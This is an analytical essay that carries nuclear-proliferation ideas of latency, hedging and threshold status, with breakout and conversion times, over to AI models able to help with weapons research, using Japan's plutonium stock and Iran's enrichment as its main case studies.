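# Weapons Latency and Hedging Applied to General-Purpose AI

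## What latency, hedging and threshold status mean

A company or government that controls an AI model able to do advanced research in biology, chemistry or computer security may be closer to having a weapon than it was without the model, though having the model does not mean it has a weapon. How close it is depends on how long it would take to go from deciding to make a weapon to having one ready for use. Scholars of nuclear proliferation have long studied this question about states. They use "latency" to mean the capacity to build a weapon that one has not built. "Hedging" means keeping that capacity on purpose, and "threshold status" means bringing it very near to completion.

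Little published work appears to apply these ideas to AI, so the comparison has to start from the nuclear definitions. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* summarises a 2014 workshop in Washington where one participant argued that nuclear latency is a special case of "strategic latency", the potential for surprise in science and technology with both civil and military uses, including biotechnology. The participants also discussed whether corporations and other non-state actors could have a latent capability, but reached no consensus.

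### Hedging and the nuclear threshold

In the 1960s some forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, but far fewer appeared. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite tried to explain why. Part of his answer was American pressure and persuasion. Another part was a strategy he called nuclear hedging, which falls between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. A hedging state deliberately builds or keeps the option to make a weapon but holds back from making one. If many governments were hedging, then a stalled nuclear programme has not necessarily failed, and an outside power that wants to prevent proliferation can achieve a good deal through delay.

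Levite returned to the subject in July 2026 with Toby Dalton, a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) define a threshold state as one that can have at least one nuclear explosive device about three to six months after its leaders decide to build it. They regard the threshold as the most advanced form of hedging. The table follows their scale, which compares threshold status with the neighbouring conditions. In the table, fissile material means the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that forms the core of a bomb.

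| Status | What the state has | Rough time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, with no specific weapons aim | Over two years |
| Hedging | An option that it created deliberately and can still reverse | Over six months |
| Threshold | A programme for fissile material, basic weapon-building and possible means of delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | The separate parts of a crude first device, and an improvised means of delivery | Weeks |
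| Weapons almost ready | Fissile cores and explosive packages, still apart from each other and from any missile or aircraft | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | Ready |

All the times are rough estimates, and the boundaries are less sharp than a table makes them look. For example, people sometimes describe any state with a serious nuclear industry as "a screwdriver's turn away" from a weapon. In their paper's scale, Levite and Dalton use the phrase for a state that is weeks from a weapon, but in the text they use it for states that need only hours or days, such as India and Pakistan in the 1990s. Both of the paper's uses describe states well past the threshold.

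Being quick enough does not by itself make a threshold state on this account. Levite and Dalton list four features that such states share:

- an intention to reach the threshold but not, at least for now, to go beyond it;
- a programme to acquire the technical and military capabilities;
- a plan for turning those capabilities into weapons quickly if the leadership so decides;
- a concept of how to use the status for political or strategic gain, at home or abroad.

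An inspector could physically examine only the programme. The other three elements exist in the minds and files of officials, which makes the full definition hard to apply from outside. For example, Levite and Dalton judge that Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but they find little public evidence of an active plan to do so. Japan is therefore close to the threshold in time but appears to lack the intention. Below, "threshold state" is defined by time alone and means a state able to build at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to.

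States have stayed at the threshold for very different lengths of time. India was there before it exploded a device in 1974 and stayed for roughly two decades before it decided to manufacture weapons. South Africa passed through it fairly quickly and built a handful of bombs. Taiwanese officials in the 1970s and 1980s said explicitly that they wanted to be at the threshold. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but it does not define those words, and Levite and Dalton conclude that a state can reach the threshold while complying with the treaty's terms.

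### The disagreement over intent

Writers on latency disagree about whether the word should cover states that want a weapon. Levite and Dalton use it only for relevant capabilities that a state accumulates unintentionally, as a by-product of a peaceful nuclear programme or some other military programme, without planning to create a weapons option. Once a government forms such a plan, it is hedging and no longer merely latent.

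Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, use "latency" to mean the capacity to build nuclear weapons, whatever its purpose. They count both Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, which was actively seeking a bomb, and the Netherlands, which has never shown serious interest in one, as having had latency. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, also separates latency from intent and defines hedging as latency plus intent. This makes hedging one kind of latency, whereas Levite and Dalton treat it as the stage after latency.

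The narrow sense has some merit because intent tends to leave physical traces. A participant in the workshop that Pilat summarised pointed out that hedging involves work on more than fissile material, such as weapon design. A state whose engineers have done that work is nearer to a bomb than a state with identical enrichment plants and no such engineers, and a definition that groups the two together misses this difference.

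But outsiders are poor judges of intent. Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that intelligence estimates and later academic studies attributed a desire for weapons to states that had little or none, because analysts did not consider other explanations for the activity they saw. States can have other motives even for work that seems unmistakably aimed at a bomb. Leaders also have reasons to deceive both foreign audiences and their own officials, and Levite and Dalton observe that nuclear work may advance before any formal decision. Their distinction between unintended latency and deliberate hedging is not entirely clear either, since they say elsewhere in the paper that latency, like threshold status, results mainly from choices by state officials.

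From here on, latency therefore means, in the broad sense, the capacity to build a given weapon within a stated time, whatever the holder intends. Hedging is latency that the holder means to keep as an open option. Including the time in the definition preserves most of the distinction drawn by the narrow one, because a state that has quietly designed a warhead could build one sooner. The broad sense also lets us assess an AI company's capacity without first deciding what the company is for, although whether access to a model amounts to latency is a separate question.

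### How researchers measure nuclear latency

Before Fuhrmann and Tkach compiled their dataset, counts of latent states ranged from five to as many as 69 because researchers measured latency differently. Several political scientists had built indices from measures of general industrial capacity, such as steel production, electricity, and the number of chemists and nuclear engineers. One of these indices gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001. Each had a research reactor, but none could make the material for a bomb, and few specialists would call any of them a latent nuclear power.

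Fuhrmann and Tkach instead looked for enrichment and reprocessing plants, either of which can in principle supply material for a bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. They started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, because they thought a country without one was very unlikely to manage anything harder. They then searched open sources for every enrichment or reprocessing plant on which construction began between 1939 and 2012. They counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued one.

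They found 241 plants in 31 countries. (The data file Fuhrmann posted in *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253.) Ten of the 31 countries later acquired nuclear arsenals, so by this measure about three times as many countries have had the capacity as have had the weapons.

One kind of plant tells us so much mainly because it produces the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs. Neither material occurs naturally in usable form, and a state without them cannot build a bomb, however good its physicists, missiles and explosives are. The plants are also scarce, as the count of 31 countries shows. Those that produce material in quantity are large and need special equipment and supplies, such as high-strength steel or carbon fibre for centrifuges, so outsiders have something to look for. Levite and Dalton describe fissile material as a bottleneck that is comparatively easy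 to observe and quantify. Here and later, a bottleneck is the step that limits how soon the whole effort can finish.

Size is the weakest of these reasons. About 40 per cent of the plants in the dataset were laboratory facilities, the smallest class, and 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret. Israel and North Korea both produced enough material for bombs without a commercial-scale plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach think journalists have a fairly good record of exposing hidden facilities, but accept that their dataset may miss some.

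A more basic limitation is that the measure doesn't capture how long a state would need to build a weapon. Their analysis counts any state with even one working plant as latent, so a country with one laboratory counts the same as one with an enrichment industry. They acknowledge that some readers will find this a strong assumption, and they record each plant's size so that others can apply a stricter test. Later writers have gone further and equated the marker with latency itself. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and international cooperation, defines nuclear latency as the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. This definition is convenient for statistics, but it leaves out all the work needed to turn the material into a weapon.

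Fuhrmann and Tkach also used their list of latent states to test whether latency benefits a country that stops short of building a bomb. In data for 1945 to 2000, a non-nuclear state with latency was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than a comparable state without it. They call the evidence preliminary, and the correlation does not establish that latency was the cause. Still, it fits the idea that states can benefit politically from a weapon they have not built. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, calls latency a "somewhat slippery" concept, but he too accepts that countries seem to gain some power to deter from being close to having a weapon.

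### Breakout time, conversion time and warning time

Public discussion of how close a country is to the bomb usually rests on an estimate of its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, sets that amount at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Analysts like breakout time because they can calculate it. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, explains that the estimate for uranium depends on how much enriched material the country already holds and how fast its plants can enrich more.

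It covers only part of the job. Eisenstadt notes that the state must still turn the material into a weapon, which takes additional time, and he reserves the word "bomb" for a device small enough to carry and tough enough to survive the vibration, acceleration and heat of delivery. Levite and Dalton name five areas in which a state needs to make progress:

- fissile material;
- building a warhead around it;
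- a missile, aircraft or other vehicle to carry the warhead;
- armed forces with the training, procedures and command arrangements to use it;
- a policy that holds the effort together.

A state can be well ahead in one area and behind in another. A state with plenty of near-weapons-grade uranium might produce a device in three to six months but need considerably longer to build a deliverable warhead.

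For most military purposes, the end point that matters is a fielded weapon, meaning one that works, can be delivered to its target and is held by people who can use it. Conversion time is the time from the decision to make a weapon until it is fielded. Warning time is the part of conversion time left after others notice the effort.

To distinguish latency, hedging and threshold status, suppose a state needs three months to make its fissile material and nine more to build a warhead, fit it to a missile and train a unit to fire it.

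- **Month 0:** the government decides to build a weapon, and its plants start enriching uranium to weapons grade.
- **Month 2:** a foreign intelligence service notices.
- **Month 3:** the state has enough material for one bomb. Its breakout time was three months.
- **Month 12:** the weapon is in service. The conversion time was twelve months, and other governments had ten months' warning.

Warning time and conversion time can change independently. If the intelligence service had noticed only in month 10, the warning time would have fallen to two months, while the conversion time would have stayed at twelve. Levite and Dalton expect a stealthy effort to take longer than an open dash, although they think nobody could estimate the difference rigorously.

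Pilat notes that a state may build the weapon while producing its material or afterwards. If the state in the example could do all its warhead, missile and training work while the centrifuges ran, it would finish in nine months instead of twelve, and fissile material would no longer be the bottleneck. It could also do much of that work before deciding to build a weapon. Having a warhead design ready by then would shorten its conversion time without changing its breakout time. Much of hedging is this kind of preparation.

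Governments trying to stop a weapon usually care most about warning time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time of one year, which RSIS says was meant to give diplomacy time to work. Eisenstadt extends the term "breakout" to ambiguous acts, such as moving highly enriched uranium to a site outside inspection, because it may be too late to respond once a state is visibly manufacturing a bomb. Levite and Dalton write that the time needed to obtain enough material for a bomb, however exactly it is calculated, gives at best a partial and imprecise idea of how long others would have to react.

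Estimates of the full conversion time are also weak because the people making them have seldom seen the whole job done under similar conditions. Scientists inside a programme know its state well but have usually never put a weapon together, and they may underestimate the difficulties or promise their leaders too much. Foreign experts tend to come from countries that already have nuclear weapons. They judge by their own experience, which may be decades old and may reflect standards of caution and reliability that a government in a hurry would not share. A single confident estimate of how many months a weapon would take therefore deserves some suspicion, whether it comes from insiders or foreign experts.

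### Terms for AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, if others overtake it.

Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules that stop a model from giving dangerous help. In the nuclear field, the word refers to the international inspection of nuclear material and plants, and "IAEA safeguards" always has that meaning here.

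Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI help than with other resources, such as the internet. A model that correctly explains a dangerous procedure therefore provides no uplift to someone who would have found and followed an equally good explanation elsewhere.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. A developer can refuse requests or close accounts if it offers a model only through its own service, but it cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

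## Japan, the standard case of nuclear latency

Japan has no nuclear weapons and no known programme to build them, but it has most of what such a programme would need. This makes it the usual example of latency. Japan also publishes detailed accounts of its plutonium and lets international inspectors check them, so outsiders can estimate its conversion time about as well as they are likely to for any country.

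### What Japan has and lacks

Japan's most important asset is separated plutonium, which reprocessing plants have extracted from used reactor fuel. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) put the total at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Only 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where plants had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract.

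The plutonium inside Japan would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per weapon, but this is only a crude guide. Most of the plutonium is in oxide powder or finished reactor fuel that also contains uranium, so engineers would have to separate it from the uranium and turn it into metal. The readily fissile forms, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, make up about two thirds of it, a much lower share than in plutonium made for weapons. Still, a first bomb would need only a tiny part of the stock.

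Japan has had the technology to reprocess fuel since the 1970s, but it recovered no plutonium in 2025. The amount of plutonium in the country still rose by 1.3 tonnes that year because fuel for the Takahama power station arrived from France. A large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the north, could add much more. Nation Thailand's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* reports that the plant is due to be completed in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and that it stores 2,968 tonnes of used fuel.

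Japan also has many nuclear and aerospace engineers and builds its own space rockets. These would help a weapons programme, but they would not supply everything it needs. A satellite launcher does not have to bring its payload back through the atmosphere to a target, and a reactor engineer may never have worked with the explosives that compress a bomb's core.

In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use during 2025. Its inspectors found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or nuclear activities. These findings are strong evidence against a hidden nuclear plant, but weaker evidence against a paper study of warhead design, which would need no nuclear material.

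### How long Japan would need

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from less than six months to about two years. The oldest comes from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Fuhrmann (2024) cites it in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, along with two others from analysts he does not name.

| Who made the estimate | Time | End point |
|---|---|---|
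| US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | Within one year | At least a crude nuclear explosive device |
| Some analysts cited by Fuhrmann | Less than six months | Apparently the same |
| Other analysts cited by Fuhrmann | About two years | Apparently the same |
| Levite and Dalton, 2026 | "A matter of months" | Nuclear weapons, of no stated kind |

None of these estimates clearly includes all the steps to a fielded weapon, so the full conversion time would probably be longer than the table suggests. Nobody has published a figure for it that deserves much confidence.

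The differences also affect whether we should call Japan a threshold state. It is one if it could build a device in less than six months, but not if it would need one or two years.

Analysts can make such estimates because they know which step usually takes longest. Fuhrmann describes obtaining fissile material as by far the hardest part of building a bomb. Japan finished this step decades ago. Countries that worked on enrichment or reprocessing took about six years on average to show that their technology worked, and ten to produce significant quantities of material. Centrifuges have been even harder to develop, and only seven of the eighteen countries that tried succeeded.

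How much time Japan's plutonium would save is less clear. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialised country with no enrichment or reprocessing might be able to build a bomb in less than a year if it made this its top national priority. If he is right, the plutonium may save Japan months compared with such a country, and the often-quoted estimate of a decade applies mainly to poorer or less determined states.

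Being able to weigh plutonium also helps. The Cabinet Office accounts for Japan's stock almost to the kilogram. For 2025 it lists 3.2 kilograms at the reprocessing plants as "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded amount and a physical count. Measurement errors or powder stuck to equipment can produce such a gap. The amount is less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

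IAEA inspection makes these figures more believable than they would be on a government's word alone. It would probably also give other countries an early warning, since the quickest route to a Japanese bomb would start with plutonium at sites that inspectors visit. Those countries would then have most of the conversion time as warning.

The public accounts have become less informative, however. Matsukubo, in *Reference Material*, complains that since late 2022 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission has reported only the combined holdings of the country's two reprocessing organisations, without details for each facility and process. No accounts of this kind cover the later steps, so outsiders can count the plutonium but have to guess how quickly Japanese engineers could design a warhead and make it work. This is probably why the estimates differ by a factor of four or more.

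### The review of the three non-nuclear principles

In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let anyone bring them into the country. The current prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, is reviewing these three non-nuclear principles as part of a revision of Japan's main security documents, which the government aims to finish by the end of 2026.

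Takaichi questions the third principle, the ban on letting nuclear weapons into Japan. According to Okaz's *بعد 81 عاماً على كارثة هيروشيما وناجازاكي.. اليابان أمام معضلة نووية جديدة*, she wrote in a 2024 book that Japan should keep the bans on possessing and producing them, but she thought the entry ban might be unrealistic while Japan relies on the United States for nuclear protection.

By early November 2026, officials were leaning towards keeping all three principles while allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), which relays a report from the Japanese agency Kyodo, calls this the leading option. For example, an American ship carrying nuclear weapons could visit a Japanese port during a severe crisis.

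This would be a smaller change than it sounds. In 2010 the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, said that the government of the day would have to decide what to do in such an emergency, and later governments have taken the same position. *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款 允許美國核動力艦艇停靠港口加強核威懾* (洪, 2026), the latest detailed account, relays reporting by the newspaper Sankei and dates working-level talks between the ruling parties to December. One foreign ministry official thought the risks of an exception outweighed the benefits. The junior coalition party wanted to go further and consider "nuclear sharing", an arrangement for using nuclear weapons jointly with a country that owns them.

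As of mid-November the government had announced no final decision. The proposed exception concerns American nuclear weapons. It would keep the ban on Japan making its own and would not shorten the time Japan would need to build one. Fakti.bg's *Pyongyang* reports that North Korea's state news agency nevertheless claimed the proposal showed Japan was seeking its own arsenal.

### What a state can gain from latency

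The idea that a country can deter attack without an assembled bomb began as a proposal for disarmament. In 1984 the American writer Jonathan Schell suggested that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and strike back, so deterrence would survive. Accidents and miscalculations would be less dangerous because no weapon would be ready to fire. Michael Mazarr developed the idea in the 1990s under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". He saw great promise in it but admitted that the analysis was still too rudimentary to make a final case.

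Schell and Mazarr imagined a world in which every country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann asks whether latency benefits unarmed countries today, while others still have the bomb. He starts from three requirements for any deterrent threat. The country making the threat must be able to hurt its opponent, there must be some chance that it will, and the opponent must believe that it will be spared if it holds back.

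He distinguishes three ways a latent state might meet them. In "deterrence by proliferation", the state threatens to build nuclear weapons if provoked, without necessarily threatening to use them. An unnamed Japanese defence official made a threat of this kind when he said that a North Korean missile landing on Japanese soil would start the process of building nuclear weapons. The threat has some force because other governments dislike the spread of nuclear weapons. A newly armed Japan would limit what its rivals could do militarily and create new risks of accidents.

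In "deterrence by delayed attack," the state goes further and threatens to build a bomb during a conflict and then use it. Japan is Fuhrmann's main example. If a crisis with China or North Korea turned into a long war, Japan might have time to produce a weapon before the war ended, and that possibility might make its rivals more cautious.

The third mechanism, "deterrence by doubt", depends on an opponent fearing that the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, for example, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops, although it had none. This mechanism gives Japan little deterrence. Fuhrmann writes that no credible analyst thinks Japan might have nuclear weapons.

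All three mechanisms have serious problems, the most obvious of which is delay. An aggressor may not think far enough ahead to consider a bomb that does not exist yet, or may expect to win before it is built. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month, and a country without nuclear weapons today probably could not assemble a bomb fast enough to affect such an invasion. People also tend to care less about consequences that arrive later. A leader who expects to be out of office by the time a rival gets the bomb may not worry much about it.

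Carrying out the threat would also harm the state that made it, because building a bomb costs a lot of money and can bring sanctions and damage alliances. A state can also carry out the threat only once. Opponents may therefore not believe it when little is at stake. For instance, when Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody had reason to expect Japan to respond by building nuclear weapons.

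The third problem is instability. A rival that sees a country getting close to a bomb may attack before the bomb is finished, or start building one of its own. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants.

Fuhrmann thinks three conditions can reduce these problems. One is that the state has enrichment or reprocessing plants that its opponents know about. These plants shorten the delay and, because they are expensive and politically awkward, show that the state is serious about keeping its options open. He compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Both could probably have built a bomb in a similar time, but only Argentina had an active programme to produce fissile material, and only Argentina worried its neighbours and other governments.

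The stakes must also be high enough to make the threat believable. Finally, the state should show restraint by convincing others that it won't build a bomb unless provoked. Restraint makes a preventive attack less likely, and deterrence by proliferation cannot work without it, because a rival that expects the bomb to appear anyway gains nothing by holding back. But a state that reassures everyone it has no bomb gives up most of the benefit of keeping others in doubt.

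### Testing the theory

To test his theory, Fuhrmann compiled a new list of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. In a talk on his book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he described one of the tests in detail. He used United Nations votes to measure how similar the foreign policies of rival countries were, in pairs, from 1946 to 2010. He then looked at whether that similarity changed after one of the two gained the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium.

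Countries that acquire such plants differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Fuhrmann used statistical matching and weighting to make the comparison pairs more alike. He also used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pairs where one rival became latent with the change over the same period in pairs where neither did. He separated countries racing for a bomb from those that were not.

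When the newly latent country showed restraint, the rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, and the effect lasted for at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar.

Besides foreign policy, *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) examines more direct measures of security: deadly military disputes, international crises and the deployment of American troops. In his talk, Fuhrmann said that restrained latent states had fewer crises, and that those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops on their soil. Restrained states could also deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

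The voting result does not directly test whether latency prevents wars, which is the most important question. Two countries can vote more alike at the United Nations without either being afraid of the other. The test also has a problem measuring restraint, because Fuhrmann coded what each latent state was doing, whereas his theory depends on what its rivals believed it was doing. He acknowledged the gap and said he now regards the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

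The case studies mostly show that leaders believe in latent deterrence. One former Japanese defence minister said latency had "very great defensive deterrent functions", and another called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. Brazilian officials wrote in a secret 1978 document that latency increased their country's bargaining power. Officials have reasons to think well of expensive programmes they are responsible for, and their belief alone does not show that China or North Korea was ever deterred.

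Kenneth Waltz, one of the best-known theorists of international relations, argued that a latent capability could not deter serious threats and would make the world less stable. He thought that if every country were unarmed but able to rearm, each would rush to build weapons for fear that another would do so first and exploit its brief advantage. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor".

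Waltz's objection is strongest against Schell's proposal. In a disarmed world, the first country to rebuild even a few bombs might be able to dominate all the others. That advantage is much smaller while nine countries have arsenals, and one of them protects Japan. But Waltz's worry about speed also applies to Japan. Fuhrmann accepts that latency helps against a rapid invasion only if the state is within days of a bomb, and even the shortest estimate for Japan is longer.

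Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark raise a different, empirical objection. In a 2017 study, they found no significant relationship between latency and being the target of a violent dispute, and concluded that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". Fuhrmann and Tkach, by contrast, found preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to be targets. The disagreement suggests that the result depends a good deal on which disputes researchers count and how they compare countries.

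Fuhrmann's later theory offers a possible explanation. If latency helps restrained states and harms those racing for a bomb, a study that combines both groups could find an average effect near zero. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. Fuhrmann predicts that the benefits "may be small and inconsistently obtained", which is compatible with many results, including some that sceptics cite.

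Japan's history doesn't settle the argument either, because the United States has promised to defend it for as long as it has had reprocessing. Fuhrmann considers American alliances a major reason why Japan has not built a bomb. If those alliances have also kept Japan's rivals from attacking, latency may have added very little. The evidence that restrained latency brings some political influence seems reasonable, but the evidence that it would stop a determined attacker is much weaker.

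### Is Japan hedging?

Japan is clearly latent, but whether it is also hedging depends on why it keeps the capability. Fuhrmann lists it among the countries that have embraced hedging, along with Brazil, Germany and Spain. The remarks by the former defence ministers support his view, since they suggest that at least some senior officials have valued the option of a bomb. The threat to build a bomb in response to a North Korean missile also supports it.

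The plutonium is more ambiguous. Japan's official policy is to hold none without a specific purpose and to reduce the stock, yet no Japanese reactor consumed any of the separated plutonium in 2025, and a new plant may soon produce more. A government might behave this way because it wanted to keep a weapons option, or because its plans for recycling nuclear fuel had fallen behind schedule.

Other facts fit a peaceful explanation better. More than three quarters of Japan's separated plutonium is abroad, where it would be little help in a rush to build weapons. The Cabinet Office says utilities will turn it into reactor fuel before it returns, as they did with the 2025 shipment. Even Takaichi, who wants to relax the third non-nuclear principle, has written in favour of keeping the ban on production.

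Japan's openness to inspection is weak evidence either way about whether it is hedging. Fuhrmann points out that hedging states usually want their adversaries to know what they could do. Publishing an inventory of enough plutonium for more than a thousand bombs can serve as a warning to some audiences even as it reassures others.

Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. In his statistical work, Fuhrmann uses "hedging" for programmes whose governments may be considering nuclear weapons but are not determined to build them. Under the stricter definition used here, the officials' remarks make hedging plausible but do not establish that it has been government policy. An active plan to turn the plutonium into weapons would be much stronger evidence, but Levite and Dalton found little public evidence of one. For now, the evidence supports describing Japan only as latent and possibly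 hedging.

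## Iran and Iraq, and the gap between bomb material and a bomb

Japan has had enough plutonium for a bomb for decades, so estimates of its conversion time depend mostly on the work that remains after obtaining the material. For Iran, officials most often quoted the time it would need to produce the material. That estimate fell from a year to less than two weeks, while official estimates of the time Iran needed to build a working device changed much less. In 1990, Iraq tried to skip producing the material but still had to do the rest of the work needed to build a bomb.

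### From twelve months to twelve days

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges and says the uranium is for peaceful reactors. Under its 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, it accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. With those limits, Iran's declared plants would have needed at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress. The one-year figure was an American goal and does not appear in the agreement.

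President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018. The following year Iran began to exceed its limits, and it later enriched some of its uranium to 60 per cent uranium-235. Weapons typically use about 90 per cent. In March 2022 a State Department official said that Iran might need as little as one week to produce enough material for a bomb.

In February 2023 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, told a congressional committee that Iran would need "about 12 days" to produce one bomb's worth of fissile material, down from "about 12 months" in 2018, Good Morning America reported. A month later General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, estimated 10 to 15 days.

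Kahl was talking only about the material. The Media Line's *Iran Will Have Enough Enriched Uranium To Make Nuke*, which reported his remarks, added that American officials did not believe Iran had the technology to build the bomb itself.

When the negotiations ended in 2015, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need a year to complete everything for a bomb other than the fissile material. They assumed Iran could do this work while producing the material, so the whole effort would also take about a year. In April 2022, a State Department official still gave the Congressional Research Service a figure of about one year for the non-material steps. That figure included the time Iran would need to fill gaps in its knowledge by the fastest reasonable route.

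Later estimates were shorter. Milley said in 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce an actual weapon, though he did not make his assumptions clear. Just before the June 2025 war, US intelligence agencies thought that Iran could probably make the material and build a bomb in three to six months. That figure comes from unnamed sources in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026).

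| Date of estimate | Material for one bomb | Device or weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, with the agreement's limits | At least a year | About a year |
| 2022 | As little as a week | About a year |
| Early 2023 | 12 days (Kahl); 10 to 15 days (Milley) | Several months (Milley) |
| Before the June 2025 war | No separate figure | Three to six months |

Between 2015 and 2022, Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week, but the estimated time to a device hardly changed. In 2015, the enrichment and the weapon work would each have taken about a year, in parallel. Faster enrichment meant that fissile material was no longer the bottleneck, but it could not shorten the total while the weapon work took as long as before. The later drop in the estimated time to a device, to three to six months, must reflect a different view of the weapon work, or perhaps a cruder weapon, since the material already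 took only days.

The shorter breakout time still mattered because it left other governments less time to respond while Iran was enriching. The one-year goal had also given negotiators a number for comparing different limits on centrifuges and stocks.

A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the breakout timeline had been useful in "selling" the agreement politically and had become a standard for judging it. But the timeline left out the work of building the weapon itself. It also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

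### What the extra time is for

Centrifuges produce enriched uranium as a gaseous compound. To make a bomb, engineers must turn it into metal, shape the metal into parts, build the explosive system that sets off the nuclear reaction, and make all of this work together. IAEA reports suggest that Iran had neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable detonation system, and the Congressional Research Service thinks Iran may also have needed more practice with uranium metal.

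The American one-year estimates measure the time to a device suitable for a test explosion, which need not be deliverable. According to American officials and the IAEA, Iran was trying to develop a warhead for its Shahab-3 ballistic missile before it halted its weapons programme in 2003. A missile warhead is harder to develop than a test device, and none of the figures in the table clearly includes the time to develop one.

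British officials treated building a bomb and building a missile warhead as separate tasks when they assessed Iraq after inspectors left in 1998. They told the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, that if sanctions ended, Iraq could possibly build a crude bomb for an aircraft in five to seven years. It would then need another two to three years to make a missile warhead, according to documents published by the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war. These estimates don't apply to Iran, because Iraq then had no means of making fissile material and was allowed only short-range missiles. But they show that professional analysts expected a substantial delay between a first bomb and a warhead.

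### Was Iran a threshold state?

In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security". He compared a nuclear weapon to a car, which needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox. He said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, but that each served its own purpose.

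The comparison illustrates latency, since Iran could point to a separate use for each component and truthfully say that it had no car. But it makes the remaining work sound easier than it was. Parts that work separately may not work together, and Iran had never assembled this car. A month after Salehi spoke, the Congressional Research Service cited an American intelligence assessment that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

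American officials nevertheless began to call Iran a threshold state. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, based the label on Iran's capabilities and on how close it was to a weapon. According to Levite and Dalton, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that enriching uranium to 60 per cent essentially made a country a threshold state. Rubio's test is too simple, because a country could own a large stock of such uranium and still be years from knowing how to make it explode.

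The definition used here requires that a country be able to produce a device within roughly three to six months. Iran did not meet it under the 2022 estimate of about a year, but did under the estimate from just before the June 2025 war.

Levite and Dalton's definition also requires an intention, a programme, a plan and a political use for the status. The programme is the easiest of these to establish. Iran had built up enough near-weapons-grade uranium for several bombs, and Levite and Dalton see no plausible civil purpose for it. Iran also had missiles, though its work on the weapon itself was less advanced.

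There is also good evidence that Iran used its nuclear threshold status politically. Levite and Dalton think this status gave Iran more freedom to attack opponents at lower levels of violence, since anyone who retaliated too hard risked pushing it to build the bomb. Salehi's interview also looks like an attempt to advertise the option, and he may have exaggerated for that reason.

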